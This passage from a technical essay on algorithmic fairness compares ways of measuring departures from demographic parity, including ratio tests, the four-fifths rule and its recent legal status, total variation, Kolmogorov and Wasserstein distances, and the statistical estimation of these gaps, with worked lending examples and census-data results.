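Rare outcomes cause a similar difficulty for acceptance rates. If an employer hires 1% of applicants from one group and 6% from the other, the rates differ by only 0.05, but the second is six times the first. The lending example also looks different if we compare ratios.

| Threshold | Acceptance rate, group 1 | Acceptance rate, group 0 | Difference | Ratio of lower to higher |
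|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The difference is the same at the lowest and highest thresholds in the table, while the ratio falls steadily as the lender becomes more selective. If the lower acceptance rate is $a$, a gap of $\varepsilon$ allows the other rate to be as high as $a+\varepsilon$, so it guarantees only that

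$$\frac{\text{lower rate}}{\text{higher rate}}\ge\frac{a}{a+\varepsilon}.$$

With $a=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the right-hand side is one sixth. Del Barrio and colleagues derive a limit of the same form from the distance between the two groups' records.

The best-known test based on a ratio is the four-fifths rule in American employment law. An employer's selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A TV gap of $\varepsilon$ guarantees this only if $\varepsilon\le a/4$, where $a$ is the lower selection rate, so a gap of 0.05 is small enough when $a$ is at least 20%. Selection rates can also satisfy one standard and fail the other. Rates of 60% and 52% differ by more than 0.05 but satisfy the four-fifths rule, because their ratio is 0.87. Rates of 6% and 1% are within the 0.05 tolerance but fail the rule, because their ratio is only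 0.17.

Ratios also have a weakness, because they depend on which outcome is counted. Acceptance rates of 99% and 94% have a ratio of 0.95, but the corresponding refusal rates are 1% and 6%, and the second is six times the first. For scarce goods such as jobs or scholarships, the ratio of acceptance rates is usually more informative than the difference. When nearly everyone gets the good outcome, the ratio of refusal rates is more useful.

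The Fairlearn guide warns against treating the four-fifths rule as a general standard of fairness and holds that it has no validity outside its original context. In one area of US law, a violation is preliminary evidence of discrimination. The complainant must still show that the practice caused the disparity, and a court considers the details of each case. An employer that passes the test can still face legal action.

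Even there, its standing has become uncertain. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which according to Mondaq have set the standard for employers, courts and enforcement agencies since 1978. The guidelines concern disparate impact, which is discrimination based on a practice's unequal effects, whether or not they are intended. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. That December, the Justice Department effectively ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, as reported in CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. On June 9, 2026, the department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, cited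 that opinion when it removed them from its hiring regulations in July.

The law firm Crowell & Moring advised its clients in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the same act, which covers employment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The four-fifths rule therefore appears not to have been rescinded as of early December 2026.

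### A stricter distance based on ratios

Dwork and colleagues also consider a distance that limits ratios directly. It is the largest absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' shares:

$$D_\infty(P_1,P_0)=\max_s\left|\log\frac{P_1(s)}{P_0(s)}\right| .$$

If this log-ratio distance is at most $d$, the probabilities of any event in the two groups differ by a factor of at most $e^d$. With $d=\log 1.25$, or about 0.22, acceptance rates and refusal rates both satisfy the four-fifths ratio at every threshold. Post-processing cannot increase this distance either.

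It is stricter than total variation in the sense that

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\le 1-e^{-D_\infty(P_1,P_0)}.$$

A limit of $\log 1.25$ on the log-ratio distance thus implies a TV gap of at most 0.2, but no positive limit on the TV gap implies any limit on the log-ratio distance. In the lending example, the largest ratio is 4, at the scores 0.2 and 0.8, so the log-ratio distance is $\log 4\approx1.39$. The inequality then allows a TV gap of up to 0.75, while the actual gap is 0.4. For the bank's premium card, the log-ratio distance is infinite.

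The stricter distance also fixes the second conclusion about inference. With equal group sizes, a log-ratio distance of $d$ means that, given any outcome, one group is at most $e^d$ times as likely as the other. The difference between the two probabilities is at most $(e^d-1)/(e^d+1)$, which is always less than $d$. However, a single rare outcome can determine the distance. An auditor who finds three premium cards in group 1 and none in group 0 would calculate an infinite distance, even from samples of many thousands.

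Differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals' data, uses the same distance. It requires that changing one person's data alters the probability of any output by only a small factor. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, use this connection to limit a related measure, the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' expected utilities. They tested AI models by having them plan a robot's route to one of two equally distant personnel officers, with a document about an employee's leave. The instructions described one officer as Tom, 25 and Asian, and the other as Mary, 55 and American. Three OpenAI models consistently sent the robot to Mary. When the researchers randomised the sensitive details before giving them to the model, the tasks were divided more evenly, and stronger privacy settings brought the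 split closer to equal. They acknowledge that this much noise can reduce performance in tasks that need group information, such as some clinical decisions.

### Information and outcomes beyond the score

All the limits on later decisions assume that those decisions depend on the score alone. A loan officer who also knows each applicant's group can accept everyone in group 1 and refuse everyone in group 0, even if the two groups have identical scores. Other information can have the same effect when it is related to group membership. If the officer sees a postcode as well as the score, the limits must use the TV gap for the pair of score and postcode, which is never smaller than the gap for the score alone and can be as large as 1.

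Several predictions can each satisfy exact parity even though a decision that combines them does not. For example, two credit bureaus might each rate half of every group "good" and the other half "poor", but always agree in group 1 and always disagree in group 0. Checking each bureau separately would show a TV gap of zero, yet a lender that accepts only applicants with matching ratings would accept everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0.

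The separate gaps do imply a limit if the predictions are independent of each other within each group. When two such predictions have gaps $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the gap for the pair is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2 .$$

This follows from matching people on each prediction in turn and multiplying the probabilities of a match. Two independent scores with the distributions of the lending example have a combined gap of 0.5, below the limit of 0.64. The best guesser's balanced error falls from 0.3 with one score to 0.25 with both. Small gaps can add up when a firm collects many scores about the same person.

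Real-world results are also outside the guarantee if they depend on group in ways that the score does not capture. Let $v_g(s)$ be the average result, between 0 and 1, for members of group $g$ who score $s$. The difference between the groups' averages is

$$\sum_s v_0(s)\big(P_1(s)-P_0(s)\big)+\sum_s\big(v_1(s)-v_0(s)\big)P_1(s).$$

A TV gap of $\varepsilon$ keeps the first sum between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ but does not limit the second. Equal access to loans can therefore lead to unequal wealth if one group faces higher house prices or less secure employment. Dwork and colleagues give the example of advertisements that both groups see equally often but only one finds appealing, so clicks reveal who belongs to that group. Song and Hong attach the same condition to their Korean profiles. Their limit of 1.81 percentage points extends to average survey answers only if fictional and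 real people in the same cell would answer alike on average, which they did not test.

The guarantee does not extend to subgroups either. Suppose half of each group is young, and a lender accepts only the young applicants in group 1 and the old applicants in group 0. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, but among the young the rate is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0. A small overall gap limits the gap only in subgroups that make up most of their group. When a subgroup is a share $q$ of both groups, its own gap is at most $(\varepsilon+1-q)/q$. This is about 0.17 for $q=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, and it imposes no restriction for $q\le 1/2$.

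Parity within subgroups does not ensure parity overall, because the groups may be distributed differently across the subgroups. Fairlearn's guide cites graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had the higher acceptance rate across the university. The data by department showed bias against women in only four of 85 departments and against men in six. Women had applied more often to departments that accepted few applicants. Both sets of figures were accurate, and which matters depends on whether one thinks a fair process should take the choice of department as given.

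### When the groups' shares of the population change

A predictor often goes into use in a population with a different mix of groups from the one that supplied its training data. If group 1 makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the overall distribution of scores is

$$\bar P_\pi=\pi P_1+(1-\pi)P_0 .$$

When the share changes to $\pi'$ and the distribution within each group stays the same, the overall distribution changes by $(\pi'-\pi)(P_1-P_0)$. It follows that

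$$\mathrm{TV}(\bar P_{\pi'},\bar P_\pi)=|\pi'-\pi|\;\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0).$$

In the lending example, if group 1's share rises from 50% to 80%, the overall distribution moves by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The acceptance rate at a threshold of 0.6 rises by the same amount, from 50% to 62%.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, build on this relation to define a predictor as fair if its predictions remain stable under certain changes in the population. For yes-or-no predictors, they prove that the most the overall acceptance rate can move when group shares change is the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates. If a predictor accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall acceptance rate lies between those figures and falls linearly as the second group's share grows. Other changes in the population correspond to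 other fairness criteria. For example, if group shares change only among people with a positive label, the true positive rate is stable only if it is equal in both groups.

The stability definition of demographic parity is mathematically equivalent to the familiar one, so it does not by itself give a new moral reason to want parity. It does give organisations a practical reason, because a lender with a small gap can predict its acceptance rate in a new region without knowing the region's mix of groups. This prediction assumes that the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. A recession that lowered everyone's scores would change the acceptance rate even if the gap were zero.

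Taturyan and colleagues tested how far this assumption holds by training predictors of income on census data from California and applying them to 11 other states. With two existing methods for reducing the gap, the rate of positive predictions still fell as the share of White residents rose. Their own method, which limits the gap and also holds the overall rate close to a chosen target, stayed closest to that target in all 11 states. Its rate still varied somewhat between states, which they attribute to differences beyond racial composition. On an older set of census data, their method lost more accuracy than competing methods when they required a very small gap.

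## Other ways to measure the same departure from parity

A bound on the TV gap covers every rule that depends on the score alone, including rules that no lender would adopt. A lender that only uses thresholds, or that only sets interest rates by a smooth formula, could accept a weaker guarantee. The usual alternatives are the rate gap at one threshold, the mean gap, the Kolmogorov distance and the Wasserstein distance. All four follow from a single curve, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates at each threshold $t$:

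$$\Delta(t)=\Pr(S\ge t\mid G=1)-\Pr(S\ge t\mid G=0).$$

In the lending example, $\Delta(t)$ is 0.3 for $t$ in $(0.2, 0.4]$, 0.4 for $t$ in $(0.4, 0.6]$, and 0.3 for $t$ in $(0.6, 0.8]$. It is zero at all other thresholds because the lender accepts everyone or no one.

### Which rules each measure covers

The rate gap is the size of $\Delta(t)$ at the threshold in use, and it covers only decisions made there.

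The mean gap is the difference between the groups' average scores, which are 0.6 and 0.4 in the example. It determines the difference in average payoff when the payoff is proportional to the score. If the lender offered each applicant \$10,000 times their score, the average offers would be \$6,000 and \$4,000. Even when the mean gap is zero, average payoffs can differ greatly between the groups if the payoff jumps or curves as the score rises.

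The Kolmogorov distance is the largest rate gap over all thresholds, here 0.4. It also covers every payoff that never falls as the score rises, because such a payoff is a sum of threshold rules. Take the offers of \$0, \$2,000, \$5,000 and \$10,000 from the previous section. An applicant gains \$2,000 by reaching 0.4, another \$3,000 by reaching 0.6 and another \$5,000 by reaching 0.8. The difference between the groups' average offers is therefore

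$$2{,}000(0.3)+3{,}000(0.4)+5{,}000(0.3)=3{,}300,$$

and it could not exceed 0.4 × \$10,000 for any rising scale of offers up to \$10,000. The Kolmogorov distance is zero only under exact parity, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves for scores in general.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. The pairing of applicants that gave the TV gap also achieves this minimum. Of the 100 pairs, 60 have equal scores and the other 40 differ by 0.5 on average, so the average difference is 0.2. No pairing can give a smaller average, because group 1's average score is 0.2 higher. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives an equivalent definition, the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. For scores in [0,1], this area is the average of $|\Delta(t)|$ over all thresholds.

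A small Wasserstein distance keeps the groups' average payoffs close when the payoff changes gradually with the score. If the payoff changes by at most $L$ per unit of score, the payoffs within a pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the scores, so the groups' averages differ by at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance. For the offer proportional to the score, this limit is \$2,000, which equals the actual difference. The stepped offers rise by \$5,000 between 0.6 and 0.8, or \$25,000 per unit, so the limit is \$5,000, looser than the \$4,000 limit from the Kolmogorov distance or the TV gap. The bound doesn't apply to a threshold rule, because the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and no finite $L$ covers the jump.

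For a yes-or-no output, coded as 0 and 1, all these measures equal the rate gap, so the choice between them matters only when the output has more than two values. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves the equivalence for the Wasserstein distance.

### The order of the measures

A score between 0 and 1 equals the share of thresholds in that range that it meets. A score of 0.6, for instance, meets every threshold from 0 to 0.6. A group's average score is therefore its average acceptance rate over all thresholds, and the mean gap is the absolute value of the average of $\Delta(t)$. This puts the measures in order:

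$$\underbrace{\Big|\int_0^1\Delta(t)\,dt\Big|}_{\text{mean gap}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\int_0^1|\Delta(t)|\,dt}_{\text{Wasserstein}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_t|\Delta(t)|}_{\text{Kolmogorov}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_E|P_1(E)-P_0(E)|}_{\text{TV gap}}.$$

The first inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in the mean gap but not in the Wasserstein distance. The second holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The third holds because "the score is at least $t$" is one of the events $E$ over which the TV gap takes its maximum. In the lending example, the four values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

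The second inequality requires a scale of length 1. On a credit-score scale from 300 to 850, the Wasserstein distance is measured in points, so we must divide it by 550 before comparing it with the Kolmogorov distance.

The mean gap and the Wasserstein distance agree in the example because $\Delta(t)$ is never negative, so nothing cancels in the mean gap. The Kolmogorov distance and the TV gap agree because the likelihood ratio $P_1(s)/P_0(s)$ rises with the score, taking the values 1/4, 2/3, 3/2 and 4. The TV gap is attained by accepting the scores that are more common in group 1, where the ratio exceeds 1. If the ratio rises throughout, these are all the scores above some point, so accepting them is a threshold rule, and no other rule separates the groups better.

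It is enough for the ratio to cross 1 once. More generally, if it crosses 1 $k$ times as the score rises, the TV gap is at most $k$ times the Kolmogorov distance. As the threshold rises, $\Delta(t)$ starts and ends at zero, changes direction at most $k$ times, and never goes further from zero than the Kolmogorov distance. Its total movement up and down is therefore at most $2k$ times that distance. This total is also the sum of $|P_1(s)-P_0(s)|$ over all scores, which is twice the TV gap.

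### An example in which the measures disagree

Several crossings can occur when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's, perhaps because the lender has better records for that group. Suppose members of group 1 score 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and members of group 0 score 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Both averages are 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6 accepts half of each group. The curve $\Delta(t)$ is −0.5 for $0.2 < t \le 0.4$, zero for $0.4 < t \le 0.6$, and 0.5 for $0.6 < t \le 0.8$. The largest rate gap is therefore 0.5, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The TV gap is 1 because the two groups have no score in common.

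| Measure | What a small value limits | Zero when | Lending example | Spread-out example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate gap at 0.6 | Decisions at that threshold | Acceptance rates match there | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mean gap | Payoffs proportional to the score | Average scores match | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | Payoffs that change gradually with the score | Distributions match | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov distance | Decisions at every threshold, and payoffs that rise with the score | Distributions match | 0.4 | 0.5 |
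| TV gap | Every decision or payoff that depends on the score alone | Distributions match | 0.4 | 1 |

The rule that separates the groups completely is to accept applicants who score 0.2 or 0.8 and refuse the rest. This would be an absurd lending policy, but many organisations use a very similar rule when they decide clear cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a person. A lender that refused applicants below 0.3, accepted those above 0.7 and had a loan officer review the others would review everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. If review means a week's delay and a request for more documents, only group 0 would face them, and neither the mean gap nor the rate gap at 0.6 would reflect this difference.

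The Kolmogorov distance still limits the gap between groups for any single band of scores. The share of a group that falls in a band is the difference between the group's acceptance rates at the band's two ends, so the gap is at most twice the Kolmogorov distance. Gibbs and Su state this bound for the discrepancy metric, the largest difference over all intervals. In the spread-out example the bound is 1, and the gap under the review rule equals it.

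### Changing the scale of the scores

Suppose the lender replaces every score $s$ in the original lending example with $0.45+0.1s$. The scores become 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, and a threshold of 0.51 accepts the same people as 0.6 did. The mean gap and the Wasserstein distance fall from 0.2 to 0.02, but the Kolmogorov distance and the TV gap stay at 0.4.

As Gibbs and Su note, the Kolmogorov distance does not change under any increasing one-to-one transformation of the scores. No one-to-one transformation changes the TV gap, even if it reorders the scores. If the lender swapped the scores 0.4 and 0.8, the TV gap would still be 0.4, but the Kolmogorov distance would fall to 0.3.

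A developer could therefore meet a target for the mean gap or the Wasserstein distance by squeezing the scores together. This is a weakness if the lender then adjusts its threshold to match. It matters less if the units are meaningful in themselves. A predicted salary determines how much someone earns, so squeezing the predictions together brings the groups' pay closer. Squeezing predicted probabilities can also be detected, because the new scores no longer match the repayment rates.

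### A test on census data

Han and colleagues argued in 2023 for replacing the usual gaps, based on two criteria. A measure should have this invariance, and it should be zero exactly when parity holds. The mean gap and the rate gap at one threshold fail the second criterion. They proposed ABPC, which is twice the TV gap and meets both criteria, and ABCC, which is the Wasserstein distance and meets only the second.

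To test whether the choice of measure changes the conclusions about real models, they trained a four-layer neural network on Adult, a dataset of 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000. They trained it in three ways: for accuracy alone, with a penalty on the mean gap, and adversarially, so that a second network could not guess a person's group from the first network's output. The table gives averages over ten splits of the data, in percent, with ABPC halved to give the TV gap.

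| Group and training | Accuracy | Rate gap | Mean gap | Wasserstein | TV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, accuracy alone | 85.5 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 32.3 |
| Race, mean-gap penalty | 85.3 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 10.8 | 31.1 |
| Race, adversarial | 80.0 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Gender, accuracy alone | 85.5 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 49.3 |
| Gender, mean-gap penalty | 85.0 | 15.6 | 1.3 | 12.9 | 40.3 |
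| Gender, adversarial | 76.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 44.0 |

For race, the penalty cut the mean gap from 20.03% to 0.81% but cut ABPC only from 64.65% to 62.21%. The chain of inequalities helps to explain this. Before the penalty, the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance were equal, so one group had the higher acceptance rate at practically every threshold. Afterwards, the Wasserstein distance was more than ten times the mean gap. The network had learned to give that group a higher acceptance rate at some thresholds and a lower one at others, so the differences cancelled in the average.

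The adversarial result for gender is harder to interpret. ABPC was 87.92%, with a standard deviation of 43.22 points across the ten runs, while every other gap was below 1%. Accuracy fell to 76.3%, barely above the roughly 75% from predicting a low income for everyone. The most likely explanation is that training squeezed the scores into a narrow range, as in the example above, without removing the difference between men's and women's scores within it. The scores still ranked people fairly well, with an average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 69%, compared with 77% for the network trained for accuracy alone. This model is almost perfectly fair when measured by the Wasserstein distance, but hardly fairer than the original when measured by the TV gap.

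Some of the published ABPC figures must be too low. On ACS-Income, a newer census dataset, the network trained for accuracy alone had an ABPC of 14.74% for gender, which implies a TV gap of 7.4%. But its rate gap was 9.14%, and a rate gap can't exceed the TV gap. Han and colleagues estimated ABPC from smoothed density curves, and smoothing tends to hide differences. The Adult figures satisfy the chain, though they may also be underestimates.

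### What recent studies measure

Few studies since then have adopted the TV gap for scores, and many still use the simpler gaps. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) develops audits that remain valid when the data shift, and defines demographic parity by the rate gap between each pair of groups. In *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction* (2026), Shi, Xie and colleagues penalise differences between groups' mean scores, because the rate gap changes abruptly with a model's parameters and is hard to minimise directly. They warn that reducing the penalty may not reduce the rate gap, so they check that gap separately.

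Other papers use the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) used it to measure departures from strong demographic parity, and *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) develops a statistical test for an approximate version. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) limits the distance between every pair of groups and compares three variants. Each variant matches people who hold the same rank in their own group. $W_1$, the version in the chain above, is the average difference between their predictions, while $W_2$ is the root mean square difference and $W_\infty$ is the largest. In the lending example these are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.4. The largest difference occurs, for instance, at the 35th percentile, where the score is 0.6 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0. $W_2$ gives more weight to large differences than $W_1$ does. *Learning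 Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) uses the square of $W_2$.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function $k(s,s')$ that says how similar two scores are. It compares the average similarity within groups to the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(S_1,S_1')+\mathbb{E}\,k(S_0,S_0')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(S_1,S_0),$$

where $S_g$ and $S_g'$ are the scores of two people drawn independently from group $g$. A small MMD limits payoffs that are smooth in a sense set by the kernel. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only under exact parity. For one family of kernels based on distance, it follows from results that Rychener and colleagues collect that MMD is the root mean square of $\Delta(t)$ over all thresholds. It then lies between the Wasserstein and Kolmogorov distances, at 0.26 in the lending example and 0.32 in the spread-out one.

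Mutual information measures how much the score reduces uncertainty about a person's group. It is zero only under exact parity and does not change under one-to-one transformations of the score. If the groups are equally large, mutual information in bits is at most the TV gap, and it is 0.15 bits in the lending example and 1 bit in the spread-out one. It also depends on group sizes. If group 0 makes up 1% of the population, mutual information cannot exceed about 0.08 bits, even when the score identifies every member of that group.

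In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare their own penalty with penalties on several of these quantities. Theirs measures the angle between the two density curves, so it is zero when the curves coincide and infinite when they do not overlap. The main results, however, report only a single demographic parity gap. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, their penalty reduced that gap from 16.5% to 2.4%, a penalty on the mean gap reduced it to 1.3%, and one on mutual information reduced it to 0.7%. These figures do not show whether the mean-gap penalty left differences in shape like those Han and colleagues found.

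Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, compares the groups' explanations instead of their scores. The method splits each prediction into feature contributions (Shapley values) and trains a classifier to guess the person's group from them. A predictor can fail this test even under exact demographic parity, for example if one feature favours a group and another disadvantages it by the same amount. Because the contributions sum to the prediction minus a constant, the TV gap between the groups' explanations is at least as large as the TV gap between their scores.

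### When the size of a difference matters

The main objection to the TV gap is that it ignores how far apart two scores are. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.501 and everyone in group 0 scores 0.500. The TV gap is 1, the same as if the scores were 1 and 0, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. If the lender uses the score to set interest rates, the Wasserstein distance describes what applicants will experience much better.

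But if the lender sets its threshold at 0.501, it accepts everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0. The Wasserstein distance between the decisions is 1, a thousand times the distance between the scores. Post-processing can therefore increase the Wasserstein distance, but it can never increase the TV gap. The Kolmogorov distance is 1 before and after thresholding.

A small Wasserstein distance does limit the rate gap at every threshold if at least one group's scores are spread out. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022) studies bounds of this kind. Suppose the density of one group's scores never exceeds $C$. If the rate gap reaches some value $K$ at one threshold, it cannot vanish immediately on both sides. In at least one direction it falls no faster than $C$ per unit of score, so the area under $|\Delta(t)|$ is at least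 $K^2/(2C)$. Since this area is the Wasserstein distance $W$,

$$K\le\sqrt{2CW}.$$

With $C=2$ and a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, the rate gap could still be as large as 0.2 at some threshold.

The threshold reply does not always justify using the TV gap. Suppose group 1's scores are spread evenly over 0.02, 0.04, ..., 1.00, and group 0's over 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99. The TV gap is again 1, because the last digit identifies the group. But the rate gap is at most 0.02 at any threshold, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Only a rule that depends on the last digit would treat the groups very differently. No loan officer would use such a rule, although a machine-learning model that takes the score as an input might learn one. The lender could prevent this by first rounding every score up to a multiple of 0.02, which would reduce the TV gap to zero.

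Probability theorists also choose among distances when they approximate one distribution by another. *Intertwinings and Stein's magic factors for birth-death processes* (2016) suggests the Kolmogorov distance where total variation is too strong, and *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) mainly uses total variation for discrete distributions and the Wasserstein distance for continuous ones.

Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective conceptual reason to prefer the Kolmogorov distance to the others. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) also treats the choice as normative and dependent on context, and points out that predictors with the same rate gap can be at different total variation distances from the nearest case of exact parity. For example, with acceptance rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and groups of equal size, a lender would have to change 20% of all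 decisions to equalise the rates. If one group made up only 10% of applicants, changing 4% would be enough.

Knowing how the score will be used narrows the choice considerably. The rate gap is enough for decisions at one fixed threshold, and the Kolmogorov distance is the natural measure if the threshold may change. The Wasserstein distance suits prices, salaries and other amounts that vary smoothly with the prediction, and the mean gap is adequate only if they vary in strict proportion to it. The TV gap is the right measure for categories with no natural order. It is also the safest when the score goes to other firms or into other models, or when the concern is that the score reveals a person's group. An auditor who does not know how others will use the score could report both the TV gap and the Wasserstein distance. A large TV gap with a small Wasserstein distance would be a reason to check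 whether any threshold or automated rule acts on the small differences between the groups.

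## Estimating the gap from data

An auditor can't observe the distributions $P_1$ and $P_0$ directly and must estimate the TV gap from the outputs for a limited number of people in each group. The simplest estimate, the TV distance between the two empirical distributions, is too high on average. For continuous scores it is almost surely 1, whatever the true gap, because no two people have the same score.

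### Counting outputs

When a predictor has a finite set of outputs, the auditor can count how many people in each group received each output, turn the counts into shares and take half the sum of the absolute differences. If the sample contains $n_g$ people from group $g$, of whom $n_g(s)$ received output $s$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac12\sum_s\left|\frac{n_1(s)}{n_1}-\frac{n_0(s)}{n_0}\right| .$$

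Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate because it uses observed shares in place of true ones. Suppose the auditor samples 50 people from each group in the lending example. The numbers of people with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are 4, 11, 15 and 20 in group 1, and 22, 14, 9 and 5 in group 0. The groups' shares at these scores differ by 0.36, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.30. The estimate is half the sum of these differences, or 0.42, while the true gap is 0.4.

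Chance makes the observed shares differ even when the true ones are equal, and the absolute value counts every such difference as positive. The expected estimate is therefore never below the true gap. Take a perfectly fair predictor with 20 equally likely outputs, and a sample of 500 people per group:

- The observed share of one group at one output has variance 0.05 × 0.95 / 500 = 0.000095.
- The difference between the two groups' shares has twice that variance, 0.00019, and so a standard deviation of 0.0138.
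- This difference is approximately normal with mean zero, so its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times the standard deviation, or 0.011.
- Half the sum over 20 outputs is 0.5 × 20 × 0.011 = 0.11.

With $k$ equally likely outputs and $n$ people per group, the same steps give an expected estimate of about $\sqrt{(k-1)/(\pi n)}$ for a predictor whose true gap is zero.

| Equally likely outputs | 500 people per group | 5,000 per group | 50,000 per group |
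|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.079 | 0.025 |

An auditor with 500 people per group and a tolerance of 0.05 would reject almost every fair predictor that has 20 outputs. The bias is much smaller when the groups really differ, because chance then rarely reverses the sign of a difference. In the lending example, the expected estimate with 50 people per group is about 0.41.

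Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance*, study the sum of absolute differences without the factor of one half. They show that the plug-in estimate has a worst-case error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so it is reliable only if $n$ is much larger than $k$. The difficulty comes from the kink in the absolute value at zero. Near the kink, their own estimator replaces the absolute value with a polynomial, which can be estimated without bias. With $n$ people, it does about as well as the plug-in estimate does with $n\ln n$, up to constant factors. Since $\ln 500$ is only about 6, this estimator reduces the need for data but does not remove it.

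### Permutation tests and confidence intervals

A permutation test shows whether chance alone could explain an estimate. The auditor pools the two samples, then repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates the estimate, perhaps several thousand times. If the predictor satisfies exact parity, the real labels are equivalent to one more shuffle, so the real estimate should look like the others. In the example with 20 outputs, the shuffled estimates average 0.11 and about 95% of them fall below 0.14. An estimate of 0.12 is therefore no evidence of a gap, while 0.20 is strong evidence.

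The test checks only for exact parity. In a very large sample it will detect gaps too small to matter, and in a small one it can miss large gaps. Subtracting the average shuffled estimate from the real one works as a bias correction when the true gap is near zero, but it overcorrects when the gap is large, because the bias is then smaller than in the shuffled data.

To judge whether the gap is within a tolerance, the auditor needs a confidence interval. Replacing one person in group $g$ changes the estimate by at most $1/n_g$. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions with this property, implies that with probability at least 95% the estimate lies within

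$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(40)\left(\tfrac1{n_1}+\tfrac1{n_0}\right)}$$

of its own expected value. The expected value in turn exceeds the true gap by at most $\frac12\sqrt{(k-1)(1/n_1+1/n_0)}$. With 20 outputs and 500 people per group, these limits are 0.086 and 0.138. The interval therefore runs from 0.22 below the estimate to 0.09 above it, and an estimate of 0.11 is compatible with any gap from 0 to 0.20. This interval is cautious because it has to hold for every pair of distributions, but even an estimate of zero would not establish a gap below 0.05.

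The ordinary bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the observed people, is a poor alternative near parity because resampling adds random variation to that already in the original sample. For the fair predictor with 20 outputs, the resampled estimates average about 0.16, and an interval covering the middle 95% of them would almost always exclude the true gap of zero.

### Continuous scores

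If scores have so many decimal places that no two people share one, the groups' samples do not overlap and the plug-in estimate is 1, whether or not the predictor is fair. *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (2020) makes this point about continuous distributions in general.

No other method works for all continuous distributions either. Jiao and colleagues recall a theorem about estimating the lowest possible error rate in telling two equally likely classes apart. For any method and any sample size, some pair of distributions makes the estimate off by almost 1/4 on average. The TV distance is 1 minus twice this error rate, so the estimate of the gap is off by almost 1/2. An auditor who ignored the data and always answered 1/2 would never be off by more than 1/2. The hard cases resemble the earlier example in which the last digit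 of the score identified the group, because the pattern can be too fine for a given sample to reveal. Every useful method therefore assumes something about the distributions or gives only a lower bound.

*On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) contrasts total variation with the Kolmogorov distance and notes that the plug-in estimate of the Kolmogorov distance converges to the true value for every pair of distributions. For a fair predictor with continuous scores and 500 people per group, that estimate averages about 0.05, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

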